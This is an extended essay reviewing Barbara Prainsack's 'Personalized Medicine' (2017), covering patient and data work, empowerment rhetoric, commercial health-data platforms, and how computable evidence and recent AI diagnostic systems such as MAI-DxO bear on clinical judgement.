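# Barbara Prainsack's critique of personalised medicine in "Personalized Medicine" (2017)

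## What is the book about, and what does it mean by personalised medicine?

Personalised medicine is the effort to tailor prevention, diagnosis and treatment to the individual patient. In the 1990s the phrase mostly meant matching drugs to people's genes. It has since grown into a much larger programme, and governments from Denmark to China have funded national strategies for it, according to *Justice and Solidarity in Post genomic Post personalized Times* (2020). Barbara Prainsack's *Personalized Medicine* (2017), subtitled *Empowered Patients in the 21st Century?*, is a critical study of that programme. Prainsack argues that personalised medicine depends on data and effort that patients supply, and asks whether they gain any power in return.

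Prainsack is a political scientist at the University of Vienna. Around the time of the book, she also held a post at King's College London and sat on a European Commission ethics advisory group, according to a World Health Summit profile. She had earlier led a cross-disciplinary project on personalised medicine with the European Science Foundation, and the *Review of Personalized Medicine* in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* traces the book to that experience. The book draws partly on interviews and documents, but it mostly synthesises existing research, much of it her own.

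### An old practice under a new name

Prainsack begins with the story advocates like to tell, that doctors used to treat everyone with a given disease alike and better measurement now lets them see how patients differ. Her first example is type 1 diabetes, which affects two or three people in a thousand in the United States and Europe. Before insulin treatment arrived in the 1920s, doctors put patients on starvation diets, and many died within months of diagnosis. For decades afterwards, patients managed the disease with a finger-prick kit and a syringe. Now there are microchip sensors, automated pumps, socks that detect the inflammation that can lead to a foot ulcer, and meters that text a child's glucose level to the parents. Such monitoring can cost five hundred dollars a month or more.

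Her other example is glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour that kills most patients within three years of diagnosis. Doctors can use molecular markers in the tumour, along with its location and the patient's age, to make probabilistic estimates of survival and response to treatment.

Prainsack objects to this story because doctors, nurses and carers have always taken the individual patient into account. Before medicine came to depend on instruments that only professionals could operate, patients' own accounts of their symptoms were often indispensable to diagnosis, and families helped to decide on care and to give it. This raises the question of why the idea of personalised medicine caught on when it did.

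General practitioners have raised much the same objection. Maier (2019), in *Personalized medicine*, wonders whether family doctors have been practising it all along. Barack Obama granted the point at the launch of the American programme in 2015, in a remark that heads the White House's *The Precision Medicine Initiative* page: "Doctors have always recognized that every patient is unique." The programme's leading political sponsor and its critics thus agree that treating patients as individuals is not new. Prainsack finds the novelty in the kind of facts about a patient that medicine now counts as relevant.

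### From genetic subgroups to whole lives

"Personalised medicine" used to have a narrow meaning. Tutton and Jamie, in *Personalized Medicine in Context*, recall how the press of the 1990s heralded pharmacogenomics, the use of genetic knowledge to develop and choose drugs, as the source of a new generation of "personalized medicines", by which it meant pills. In 2004, Hedgecoe's *The Politics of Personalised Medicine* was still mostly about pharmacogenetics, with chapters on Alzheimer's disease and on cost-effectiveness.

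Warfarin, a blood thinner, is the standard example. Too high a dose causes bleeding, and the right dose is hard to guess. Two genes account for most of the variation in how people react, so testing patients for variants of these genes can guide the dose. Discussing the case in *Me Medicine v. We Medicine*, the medical ethicist Donna Dickenson suggests that "small group medicine" would be a better name than "personalised medicine", since the test assigns a person to a group and the prediction holds for the group. The glioblastoma markers also assign patients to groups and support predictions about those groups.

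By the time Prainsack was writing, policy papers and politicians' speeches used the term in a wider sense, which she adopts. She describes it as the "data-intense characterization of individuals at different stages of health and disease" over a lifetime. It still includes genes, but also scans, diet, daily habits and the records of physical examinations. Falling costs contributed to this shift. Over the preceding decade, the price of sequencing a human genome had dropped faster than it would have under Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years.

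Prainsack also uses "personalised medicine" to cover two rival terms, *stratified medicine* and *precision medicine*. Stratified medicine means grouping patients by their risk or likely response to treatment, and treating them accordingly. Chan and Erikainen (2018) report in *What's in a Name?* that some people think this label is more honest, but it never caught on in the United States, where it evokes social stratification and racial profiling. American policymakers chose "precision medicine", which some authors use to mark the move beyond genetics to lifestyle and environment. Chan and Erikainen also see this term as politically convenient, because it drops the overambitious promise of "personalised" but keeps the appeal of tailored care.

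The National Research Council's *Toward Precision Medicine* (2011), the report that shaped the programme, gives a more mundane reason for the choice. The committee explained that people who prefer "precision" do so partly because the word is less likely to suggest that every patient will get a different treatment. The committee itself used both terms to mean that doctors classify people into subpopulations that differ in their susceptibility to a disease or their response to a treatment, and then direct the treatment to those who will benefit. It took this definition from a panel of presidential science advisers.

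That definition does not fit well with one of Prainsack's claims. She writes that personalised medicine, in its extreme form, means that there are as many diseases as there are people, and that common disease labels become obsolete. She cites the Council's report in support, but the Council wanted better disease categories, and its definition still relies on groups. The extreme form is a fair extrapolation from the rhetoric about each patient's uniqueness, but a less fair account of what the committee proposed. Her warnings about individualism therefore apply more directly to how people have promoted the programme than to its official definition.

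### The country doctor and the health map

To show what has changed, Prainsack turns to *A Fortunate Man* (1967), a portrait of an English country doctor by the critic and novelist John Berger, with photographs by Jean Mohr. The e-book edition of *Personalized Medicine* wrongly gives Berger's first name as Peter. Berger spent three months of 1966 in the Forest of Dean shadowing a general practitioner named John Sassall, and his book became standard reading for trainee doctors. Prainsack quotes its advice that doctors, to recognise an illness, "must first recognize the patient as a person".

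Berger's doctor considered his patients' living conditions, their families and friendships, and their state of mind. Doctors who made house calls already knew such things or learned them by talking. Prainsack notes how close this is to the slogans of precision medicine, which also promises to see the whole person. But precision medicine looks at genetic predispositions, clinical data and lifestyle information, and aims to combine them in a *personal health map*, a layered record that guides diagnosis and treatment. The knowledge used to be a story that somebody told, and is now structured, digital data that a computer can process.

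The contrast is a little rosy as history. A reviewer of the 2015 reissue of *A Fortunate Man* warned in the *British Journal of General Practice* that anyone expecting praise of idyllic country practice would be disappointed, and called the book's hero "a deeply troubled individual". A portrait of one unusual doctor also cannot show how well most patients fared in the 1960s. Prainsack's point still holds, because it concerns what sort of information doctors used, not how well they used it.

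The health map originated in a 2011 report on the classification of disease from the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. The director of the National Institutes of Health had asked for the committee that wrote it. The report begins with two typical patients. One has had surgery for breast cancer, and her doctor can choose among therapies according to the molecular features of the tumour. The other learns at forty that he has type 2 diabetes. His diagnosis gives little information about what has gone wrong in his body, and he will probably get metformin, a drug already more than fifty years old.

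The committee attributed that difference partly to how diseases are classified. Existing systems define diseases mainly by symptoms and by what tissue looks like under a microscope, so they can separate conditions that share a cause. For example, mutations in a single gene, LMNA, cause a form of muscular dystrophy, a nerve disorder and a kind of premature ageing, but the standard classification treats these as only distantly related.

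What the National Research Council proposed had several stages:

- An "Information Commons" would hold molecular data, medical histories (with details of patients' social and physical surroundings) and health outcomes for large numbers of people. Clinics would gather this in the course of ordinary care.
- Researchers would mine the Commons and combine the results with published biology to build a "Knowledge Network of Disease".
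- Findings that held up would go into a "New Taxonomy", either as a revision of the international classification or as a separate system alongside it.

The committee modelled the Commons on geographical information systems, the technology behind Google Maps, which stack layers of data such as roads, postcodes and land use over the same ground. In the committee's version, the bottom layer is the individual patient. The committee pointed out a flaw in this comparison. On a street map, location ties all the layers together, so a vertical line through them connects related facts, but patients do not line up in the same way across layers. Two people with similar symptoms and gut bacteria may have very different genomes.

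Prainsack asks where the data for this scheme are supposed to come from. A hospital does not hold a record of how a patient's mood changes over time, or a daily record of how she has functioned since starting a new drug. Such data have to come from sensors, phones and people's homes, and somebody has to collect them and hand them over. Much of the book follows from this observation. A map that includes data from private life depends on what Prainsack calls *patient work*, a term she borrows from the sociologist Anselm Strauss and colleagues. She uses it to mean the time, effort and data that patients put into their own care and into research.

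Four years later the vision became federal policy. Obama mentioned the precision medicine initiative only briefly in his 2015 State of the Union address, as Grant reported in *Obama Enumerates Precision Medicine Initiative*. He requested $215 million for it on 30 January, as part of the 2016 budget, though Prainsack writes that he announced the sum in the address. The White House fact sheet from that day, *President Obama's Precision Medicine Initiative* (2015), promised "a new model of patient-powered research". The initiative later became the All of Us Research Program, which is building a large public data set on genes, environment and lifestyle.

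Prainsack says that the promise of power for patients and the need for their data arrived together, and the official language supports her. The mission statement on the White House's page mentions policies that "empower patients", and a sentence further down the page reads "Participant-contributed data is the foundational asset of PMI". She thinks this is no coincidence. The *Review of Personalized Medicine* quotes her remark that the call for participation has come when medicine is "particularly hungry for data".

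### Between the enthusiasts and the critics

Prainsack singles out Eric Topol among the enthusiasts. Topol, an American cardiologist, popularised the "Google Maps" comparison and expects patients with such maps to make most diagnoses themselves. Scripps Health, his own institution, describes his message in *Scripps Researcher Lays Out Future of Individualized Medicine* as a convergence of the digital and the biological that will radically transform medical practice. Topol has also written, as Dickenson quotes, that until now there was "no way to establish one's biologic or physiologic individuality". A defender of the country doctor could accept that claim and reply that a patient's individuality was never only biological.

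The sociologist Richard Tutton is more suspicious. He works in the sociology of expectations, which studies how confident predictions about a technology help bring it about by creating the networks that then develop it. On Prainsack's account, Tutton holds that personalised medicine overturns the fiction of the standard patient, the nineteenth-century ideal in which everyone with a disease shows the same typical signs. But he also sees serious drawbacks, because it shifts attention from the social determinants of health, meaning the conditions in which people live and work, to an imagined technological fix. In his view, it also benefits companies, and talk of personal risk draws patients into governing themselves.

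In *Me Medicine v. We Medicine*, Dickenson argues that people historically came to live longer because of vaccination, clean water and screening for tuberculosis, and she fears that enthusiasm for personal technologies is pushing such measures aside. Her best example is umbilical cord blood. Private banks store it for a fee, for the child's own possible use, while public banks make it available to anyone and get better clinical results. If enough parents choose private banks, the public ones run short, so choices that look harmless individually can together damage a common resource.

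Prainsack summarises Dickenson as treating personalised medicine as political rhetoric that is driven by corporate interests and fosters "ruthless individualism". This summary is a little harsher than Dickenson's own work. Dickenson accepts that gene-guided warfarin dosing would be a real benefit if the evidence supported it, and has also written that Me Medicine is not "an inevitability".

Prainsack agrees with much of this criticism. She points out that her two opening examples are out of reach for most of the world's population. That includes many people in rich countries, where a missing bus connection, the fear of losing a day's work or a clinician's unconscious racial bias can keep somebody from good care. But she disagrees with the critics about what follows. According to the publisher's description of the book, she rejects both celebrating patient participation as empowerment and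 dismissing it as exploitation, and argues that personalised medicine can feed an individualism centred on technology but can also open new ways to strengthen solidarity. According to the University of Vienna's announcement of the book, personalised medicine does not inevitably undermine health care based on solidarity, but avoiding a radical shift of responsibility onto individuals would require rethinking how health systems are organised and what incentives they create.

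Prainsack's thesis is therefore conditional. The same glucose meter or genome test may help patients or let others exploit them, depending on the institutions around it. This is more plausible than either view she rejects but also harder to disprove, so the strength of her argument depends heavily on how precisely she can name the conditions. The book has eight chapters. After the introduction, Prainsack discusses the patient as researcher (chapter 2) and as a constant transmitter of data (3), then empowerment (4), profit (5) and individualism (6). Chapter 7 covers what counts as evidence, and the conclusion returns to patient work.

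## What does personalised medicine ask of patients, and what is "personalisation from below"?

Prainsack argues that supplying the data clinics lack takes patients time and effort and exposes them to monitoring, and that talk of empowerment draws attention away from these burdens. These patients usually have little say over what others do with the data.

Some data are collected without consent. Prainsack points out that websites "pull" data from people who come to look something up, often without their knowledge, and that the internet has turned from a source of information into a tool for gathering it. Making the data usable also takes work, because data sets often do not fit together and somebody has to catch mistakes when data are entered. In her view, this work too requires help from patients.

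### Patient work and the diabetes example

According to *The Sociological Perspective of Users’ Invisible Work* (Trupia, Mathieu-Fritz and Duong, 2021), Strauss introduced the term "patient work" in the early 1980s. He was writing about chronic illness, where treatment fails unless patients carry out a series of daily tasks outside the hospital. Patients and professionals don't usually think of these tasks as work, but Strauss did because patients have a place in the division of medical labour alongside doctors and nurses.

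He distinguished several kinds of work. "Illness work" means watching one's own body and organising daily care, while "biographical work" means rethinking a future that the illness has changed. Care also involves "machine work" (using, checking and repairing equipment), "clinical safety work" (anticipating and correcting problems) and "sentimental work" (coping with emotions).

Type 1 diabetes involves all of these. A patient using a finger-prick kit and a syringe has to carry them, find somewhere to use them, draw blood, read the number, work out a dose and inject it. Mathieu-Fritz and Guillot compared this routine with wearing a glucose sensor on the arm. In Trupia and colleagues' summary of the comparison, finger pricks hurt, need planning, reveal the illness to other people and interrupt conversations. The sensor is quicker and more discreet. With it, patients can check their glucose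 in company, do so more often and plan their treatment differently.

New technology can therefore reduce patients' work, but it also creates new work. More frequent readings give patients more numbers to interpret and act on, and patients who monitor themselves take over part of what used to be the clinic's job. Prainsack describes the ideal behind the newer devices as keeping glucose within very narrow ranges by monitoring it closely. Other people may join in the monitoring. A meter that texts a child's glucose level to the parents reassures them, but it also lets them supervise the child.

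Who gets this bargain depends on the price, which Prainsack puts at five hundred dollars a month without citing a source. Patients who cannot afford it still have to do all the work of finger-prick testing, and they do not contribute the continuous readings that researchers want.

### The work of making sense of data

Strauss was writing before patients had smartphones. Fiske, Prainsack and Buyx (2019), in *Data Work*, bring the idea up to date. By "data work" they mean the technological, analytical and emotional effort that people throughout health care put into making data clinically and personally meaningful. They divide it into three areas and invent a patient for each:

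- **Supporting digital data practices.** G likes the look of an app that would combine his heartbeat, steps and sleep with his weight, blood pressure and glucose. Then he reads the terms of service and realises that using it signs the rights to his data over to the company. After pages of legal language, he wonders whether he is just being uptight.
- **Interpretation and contextualisation.** L is thinking of having a child when her brother reports that, according to a commercial DNA test, he may carry a genetic condition. The company's leaflet warns that accuracy can vary by ethnicity, and L has Ashkenazi heritage. She does not know what a result would mean for her, or whether her doctor is the right person to ask.
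- **Inclusion and interaction.** P, an elderly man, is entering hospital when he gets a request to opt in to a scheme that calculates health and frailty scores for patients. He is not sure what this means or what will become of his information. Insurers, Fiske and colleagues warn, might one day reuse such scores.

These vignettes show what the work involves, but not how much of it there is. The same team's survey of health professionals in Schleswig-Holstein, in northern Germany, provides better evidence. Respondents complained repeatedly about the time they spent explaining why an online genetic test was irrelevant, or why a therapy from a patient website was not the best choice. So doctors and nurses do a good deal of data work too, and Fiske and colleagues observe that nobody has made room for it in their schedules or training.

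They leave open whether anyone should pay for it. Some patients think so, at least for research. In *Personalised prevention*, Kreeftenberg, Henneman and colleagues (2025) spoke to 29 patients and advocates in 16 European countries, and participants wanted compensation for the time they gave to studies. One called it "a matter of respect". The researchers recruited them through two advocacy organisations, so they were unusually committed. If even they want payment, a system that needs data from nearly everyone probably shouldn't rely on goodwill.

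### Empowerment and the cost of saying no

Advocates of participatory medicine describe all this activity as a gain in power. In *The Powers of Participatory Medicine*, Prainsack (2014) criticises a well-known definition by Gilles Frydman and colleagues, in which patients stop being "mere passengers" and become "responsible drivers of their health", while providers "encourage and value them as full partners". She argues that patients who need encouragement from professionals still depend on those professionals for their power. She also points out that a driver does not necessarily choose the destination, and needs money for the car and the fuel.

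Prainsack instead pictures a public road network where some people ride makeshift bikes and others take buses or drive sports cars. They choose their own vehicles and companions. They are also free to stay off the road, since "the opportunity for participation must not become a duty."

Taking part can become an obligation without anybody ordering it. The *Review of Personalized Medicine* reports Prainsack's argument that people cannot opt out without significant disadvantages, and that new devices require users to "give back" in ever broader ways, so that they are always "turned on". For example, once a surgery takes most of its bookings online, a patient who stays offline has a harder time getting seen. Similarly, a patient with diabetes may have the right to refuse a sensor, but that right is worth little if the clinic no longer supports people who prick their fingers.

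Patients take on more responsibility as they participate more. In their joint review of the book, the gender scholars Blum and Surkan quote Prainsack's remark that patients must be ready "to take the blame if things go wrong". They think patients are most likely to be blamed in privatised systems such as that of the United States, where people are expected to know and reduce their own risks. But Prainsack argues that social circumstances largely determine which choices people can make.

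Her claim that the language of empowerment conceals these burdens is harder to establish. It rests largely on her reading of slogans, and Frydman's phrase "responsible drivers" makes the burden explicit. To find out whether patients feel misled, someone would have to ask them. The slogans do leave out who else uses the data, and for what.

In 2018, detectives in California identified the Golden State Killer by matching crime-scene evidence with a DNA profile that a member of his family had uploaded to a genealogy website. As Fiske and colleagues note, people who volunteer such data have not consented to police use. The killer had not uploaded anything himself, and anyone else whose relative uploads a profile is just as easy to find, even if they choose not to share their own data.

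### Who goes missing from the data

Prainsack also argues that digital booking, video consultations and electronic records create new patterns of exclusion, on top of those that poverty already causes. According to the *Review of Personalized Medicine*, her second chapter explains that a lack of technological literacy can also shut patients out, and that the resulting data sets leave out people who are older, less educated or from poorer countries.

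This matters because the data guide the care of the person who supplies them, and researchers also pool them to work out what is normal, what is risky and which treatments work. Suppose a research team estimates how glucose usually behaves overnight from the readings of people who wear an expensive sensor. These people will tend to be richer than other patients, and may eat, sleep and work differently. A doctor who applies the estimate to a night-shift cleaner may get it wrong, and could not detect the mistake from the data. Collecting more readings from the same sort of people makes the estimate more exact but not more representative.

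Fiske and colleagues use the phrase "missing bodies" for people whose needs and behaviour drop out of medical decisions in this way. Because they are excluded, they go without the new tools, and the evidence that shapes everybody's care fits them less well.

Participants in the European interviews raised the same worry about ethnicity. One overstated the case by saying "We never collect data for non-white populations", and argued that treatments are therefore unfit for purpose. Researchers who set out to hear from the public still hear mainly from people with the time and confidence to answer. Kreeftenberg and colleagues report that participants in these interviews tended to be older and more highly educated, and 21 of the 29 were women.

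Including people who are missing from the data conflicts somewhat with Prainsack's worry about surveillance, because it exposes them to monitoring they now escape. Her position is consistent only if the people included get more control over the data than participants have had so far.

### PatientsLikeMe, CureTogether and 23andMe

Prainsack's test cases for that control are two websites where patients share their symptoms. According to *The Impact of Online Social Networks on Health and Health Systems*, two brothers founded PatientsLikeMe in 2004 after helping to care for a close relative with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control the muscles. Blum and Surkan count three founders, all engineers with loved ones who had the disease. The founders hoped that patients would support one another and that researchers would use the data to develop treatments faster. The site was only for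 people with ALS until 2011, when it opened to every condition. It later claimed more than 250,000 users.

Alexandra Carmichael and Daniel Reda started CureTogether in 2008. Both were pioneers of the self-tracking movement, whose followers measure their own bodies and habits. Users of the site recorded how severe their symptoms were and how they responded to treatment. The site pooled the anonymised answers so that people could see what had worked for others like them.

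The two sites offered patients much the same thing but made money differently. Blum and Surkan, summarising the book, describe PatientsLikeMe as a business from the start, which sells its members' data to third parties without their input and keeps the profits. They write that CureTogether was originally a nonprofit, but the genetic testing company 23andMe bought it in 2012. Prainsack explains that the plan was for users to upload their genomes and find patients who resembled them genetically as well. In 2014 she already doubted that this would happen, because the US Food and Drug Administration had ordered 23andMe to halt operations until it could back up its health claims.

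23andMe also encouraged its customers to fill in surveys and suggest research projects, and spoke warmly of community. Many customers were annoyed to learn that it had applied for patents on discoveries made with their data. The anthropologist Ayo Wahlberg argues more generally in *Justice and Solidarity in Post genomic Post personalized Times* that companies often govern research that looks patient-led, and profit from the unpaid labour of patients who keep symptom diaries.

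Members did get something in return for their data, since they could compare treatments and find people in the same situation. *Taking patient involvement seriously* recounts how 348 patients organised themselves through PatientsLikeMe after a small study suggested that lithium slows ALS. They took the drug and were able to rebut the result. This is hard to reconcile with a picture of patients as passive transmitters of data, because they chose a question that mattered to them and got an answer. Still, running a study on a company's website does not give patients a vote on the sale of the data or of the company.

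Both companies have since changed hands. In 2019 the US government made a Chinese investor, iCarbonX, give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe for national security reasons, and UnitedHealth Group, which owns one of the largest American health insurers, bought the company. 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. That summer, a nonprofit led by its co-founder Anne Wojcicki outbid the drug company Regeneron and bought the business, including the genetic data of millions of customers, for $305 million.

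These events support Prainsack's argument about control more than her argument about profit. In one case a nonprofit became part of a company, and in the other a company's data went to a nonprofit, but the people who supplied the data did not choose the new owner either time. 23andMe's customers could delete their own data before the sale but could not decide together who should have the rest. Prainsack warned in 2014 that companies might buy up citizen-led platforms if public bodies ignored them. That warning has also held up well, though public ownership alone would not have given users a vote.

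### Two meanings of "personalisation from below"

Prainsack uses "personalisation from below" to describe medicine that relies on what patients contribute. She had earlier listed the book as forthcoming under the title *Personalization from Below: Participatory Medicine in the 21st Century?* The phrase appears on page 11, where she also introduces patient work and remarks on medicine's demand for data.

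Berti Suman, Heyen and Micheli (2023), in *Reimagining health services provision for neglected groups*, take Prainsack's "personalisation from below" to mean the data and other efforts that patients contribute within the existing model of personalised medicine. The surrounding text makes this a likely reading. In this sense, "below" refers to where the data and work come from, whoever is in charge. A diabetic who uploads glucose readings is personalising medicine from below, even if a manufacturer decides what to do with them.

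Berti Suman and colleagues redefine the phrase to mean research on people's own health that civic organisations, patient groups, local communities or individual laypeople organise and lead. It must produce knowledge useful both to science and to the participants or public health services, and it must serve a collective purpose beyond profit and personal health. They are thinking especially of groups whose conditions researchers and policymakers have neglected. The symptom diaries that PatientsLikeMe members keep are the kind of patient contribution Prainsack has in mind, but Berti Suman and colleagues exclude the site from their definition because it is commercial.

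Their leading example is Isala, a University of Antwerp project on vaginal bacteria. These bacteria matter for women's health and reproduction, but scientists knew little about how they vary in the general population. More than 4,500 women gave detailed information about their health and sent in swabs they had taken themselves. Isala addresses the problem of missing bodies by collecting data on a subject that medicine had neglected. It fits the new definition less well, because university scientists ran it as part of a project funded by the European Research Council, and laypeople supplied the samples without leading the research. Although its cause is better than most, Isala therefore looks closer to Prainsack's sense of the phrase.

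An Italian campaign about vulvodynia, a persistent and unexplained genital pain, was a clearer example of personalisation from below. Patients and doctors posted their experiences on social media, without researchers as go-betweens, and the campaign led to a bill to recognise the condition in law. But it produced more publicity and mutual support than research.

Data cooperatives come closest to the new definition. In organisations such as Salus.Coop and MiData, members pool their health information and decide together how it is used, which 23andMe's customers could not do. Berti Suman and colleagues admit that these initiatives are still small and niche. Members also have to find time to run them as well as collect the data, so patients gain power partly by taking on more work.

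## What happens to medical judgement when evidence has to be computable?

A data cooperative can decide who uses its members' records, but not which records doctors accept as evidence. Prainsack argues that medicine's idea of evidence has changed since the days of Berger's country doctor, and that "structured, digital, quantified, and computable" data now count for more than patients' stories.

Part of this change is medicine's growing reliance on biomarkers, which Prainsack, borrowing a word from an earlier author, calls "biomarkerization". A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body that indicates a stage of health or disease, such as the level of glucose in the blood or of a growth factor in a brain tumour. Such measurements have clear benefits. Two hospitals can compare their readings, and a doctor can follow a number for years or get one from an unconscious patient. Prainsack doesn't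 want to give these benefits up, but she worries that information loses standing when nobody can easily measure it.

### What a form leaves out

A patient's story can contain clues to a diagnosis, as in a case from a Microsoft study that *Science* published in October 2026. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the study from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a patient who had been falling over for months. The patient had weak legs and bleeding gums, bruised easily and was losing teeth. The patient had also had a gastric bypass, an operation that makes the stomach smaller, and rarely ate fruit. Together these facts point to scurvy, a lack of vitamin C, which a blood test confirmed.

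A standard form would probably have recorded the falls, the bruises and the operation. It would have recorded how much fruit the patient ate only if its designer had thought to ask, and then perhaps as a number of portions a week. If the patient had explained that fruit had caused stomach pain ever since the operation, the doctor could have linked the diet to the surgery and seen that advice to eat more oranges was unlikely to work. The doctor could not have learned either from the number of portions.

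Kenis (2025), in *Appropriating Empowerment*, cites Prainsack among others for the idea of a "tacit data hierarchy", in which precision medicine puts data that are easy to quantify above narrative evidence, which seems subjective and is hard to compute. Advocates try to include patients' experience, often through standardised questionnaires that turn it into scores. Kenis objects that patients then have to fit their experience into the answers on offer. Some projects infer experience from behaviour instead of asking patients. The AURORA study of post-traumatic stress used movement sensors, typing patterns, the length of phone calls and location data. But someone who makes shorter calls may be withdrawing from friends, or may just have started a job with long shifts.

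Stories also have a weakness, because they help only when a clinician is willing to listen. Kenis also reviews evidence that clinicians dismiss women's pain as psychosomatic and undertreat Black patients because of racial stereotypes. A questionnaire at least ensures that somebody asks about pain and records the answer. Scores therefore become a problem when they are the only way a patient's experience can affect a decision, and Prainsack's contrast should not be read as one between humane stories and cold numbers.

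### Two futures for the same machines

According to Blum and Surkan, Prainsack describes two possible futures on page 89 of the book. In one, care centres on "evidence produced by technical devices and algorithms". In the other, patients and doctors decide together, and dialogue and the patient's "subjective" values determine how they use that evidence.

Both futures could contain the same devices. Take a woman with type 1 diabetes who wears a glucose sensor. Keeping her glucose low reduces the risk of long-term damage but makes a dangerous drop more likely. If she lives alone and is afraid of passing out in her sleep, she may prefer to keep her glucose a little high at night. In the future where the device determines her care, those readings count as poor control and her app prompts her to correct them. In the other, she and her doctor talk it through, agree on a higher target for the night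 and change the setting.

Most clinics already do some of both, so real care is less divided than the contrast implies. The contrast still suggests a practical test for any new device, which is whether the patient and doctor can change its aim. Some readers think patients and doctors are already losing that power. The sociologist Adele Clarke, endorsing Prainsack's book, wrote that doctors lose autonomy as algorithms and health maps "displace clinical judgement". Kenis reports that Mira Vegter similarly thinks the All of Us programme casts the doctor as a data consultant who guides patients through their own numbers.

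### The objection to black boxes

A black-box algorithm gives an answer without showing how it was reached. A company may be keeping the method secret, or, as with large neural networks, even the developers cannot fully trace it. The *Review of Personalized Medicine* reports that Prainsack wants health care to do without such algorithms, and Blum and Surkan connect this demand to her wish to reduce the power of corporations over citizens. The demand also follows from her preference for shared decisions, because a patient can hardly discuss a recommendation with her doctor if neither of them knows the reasons for it.

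One could reply that doctors cannot always explain their judgements either. An experienced radiologist may see that a shadow looks wrong without being able to say why, and colleagues trust that judgement because the radiologist has usually been right. On this view, good test results could stand in for an explanation.

But a test shows only how well software does the task its makers chose, and sometimes they chose the wrong task. Kenis cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it ranked Black patients as less needy. It predicted costs quite well, so testing its accuracy would not have exposed the fault. The researchers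 found the fault because they knew what the software predicted and could compare that with how ill people were.

This supports requiring companies to disclose what their software aims to predict and whose data it learned from, which is a narrower demand than a ban on black boxes. Companies can always disclose this, even if nobody can explain every step of the calculation.

### Who reads the scan?

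Prainsack's fourth chapter applies these concerns to radiology. According to the *Review of Personalized Medicine*, she argues that quantified imaging takes expertise away from radiologists and gives companies a role in diagnosis. Radiologists who read scans by eye draw on years of comparing scans. Quantified imaging replaces part of that skill with measurements, such as tumour volume or tissue density, which software can check against a threshold. The person who sets the threshold, who may well work for the company that sells the software, makes part of the diagnosis in advance.

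The reviewer objects that radiologists' own accounts are missing from the chapter. People often find practical ways to live with technology that seems to disempower them. Radiologists might even welcome software that automates the "grey" parts of their work or frees time for other tasks.

Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which reported its results on cancer detection in 2025, supports the point about time. The trial covered more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software gave each mammogram a risk score, then two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest. Compared with the usual method, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms.

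These radiologists kept control of the diagnosis, since they still decided which women to call back, but a company's risk score determined how many experts looked at each scan. That is the sort of influence Prainsack predicted. The trial measured only cancers and workload, so it cannot show whether radiologists felt that their expertise counted for less, or whether they will stay as skilled if they read far fewer scans. Finding out would require interviewing them and following them for years, and the reviewer is right that the book needed at least the interviews.

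### Topol's forecast and the state of AI diagnosis

Eric Topol goes further and predicts that patients with personal health maps will make most diagnoses themselves. Prainsack reports this prediction without endorsing it, and adds that even enthusiasts who doubt it want the maps. AI has since become very good at diagnosis, but not through such maps.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes how the Microsoft study tested this. The AI gets a short summary of a real case that does not reveal the diagnosis. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second program, the "gatekeeper", answers from the full case report and invents a realistic test result where the report has none. A third program scores the final diagnosis against the correct one.

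According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22% on the hard cases. It also notes that the physicians worked alone, so the study did not compare the system with the teams of specialists who often handle such cases in hospitals.

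In the scurvy case, according to 字母榜, GPT-5 working alone fixed on a nerve disorder, ordered one test after another and finally attributed the illness to a mixture of causes. In MAI-DxO, a single model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another chooses tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch the costs and check the work. This panel connected the bleeding gums with the operation and the lack of fruit.

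That result complicates Prainsack's contrast between stories and computable data. When her book came out, somebody usually had to code a patient's story into fields before software could do much with it, but language models can use the story without this step. MAI-DxO also did not need a health map or years of sensor readings. It asked about one patient and ordered tests as questions came up, much as a doctor does. If this approach holds up in practice, the case for collecting ever more data from healthy people's daily lives will have to rest more on prevention and research than on diagnosis.

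Still, the gatekeeper could mention the fruit only because a clinician had once thought it worth writing down. Patients in a surgery leave things out, contradict themselves and bring up things nobody asked about. Brodeur and colleagues had earlier tested a language model on 76 emergency department cases. At first assessment, it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for doctors. The model worked from text alone, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) notes that clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

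The evidence is more mixed on *differential diagnosis*, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. Brodeur's reviewers rated the model's lists as equal to or better than those of the attending physicians. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that another team, led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School, found language models accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the possibilities. The two teams scored the models differently, so their findings may not conflict. A weak list matters because doctors use the list to decide which tests to order next. MAI-DxO's ranked list and its resident sceptic address this step.

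AI can therefore already beat general physicians at diagnosing written cases. Topol's forecast also depends on patients getting good diagnoses when they use such a system themselves, which neither the Microsoft study nor Brodeur's tested. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The company has given no start date, according to EconoTimes. Even if the system does well there, "patients diagnosing themselves" will overstate the patients' role, because they will answer questions and get tests done while the software does the reasoning.

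### Who decides what counts?

These scores show how often a system names the right disease, but they cannot show who should decide what counts as evidence or as a good outcome. The Microsoft test used the diagnosis in the published case as the right answer, which is a sensible standard for scurvy. For a patient with glioblastoma, the diagnosis may be certain while the treatment decision is still hard, because another round of chemotherapy might add some weeks of life and take up most of them. A more accurate system would estimate those weeks better, but it could not establish what they are worth to the patient.

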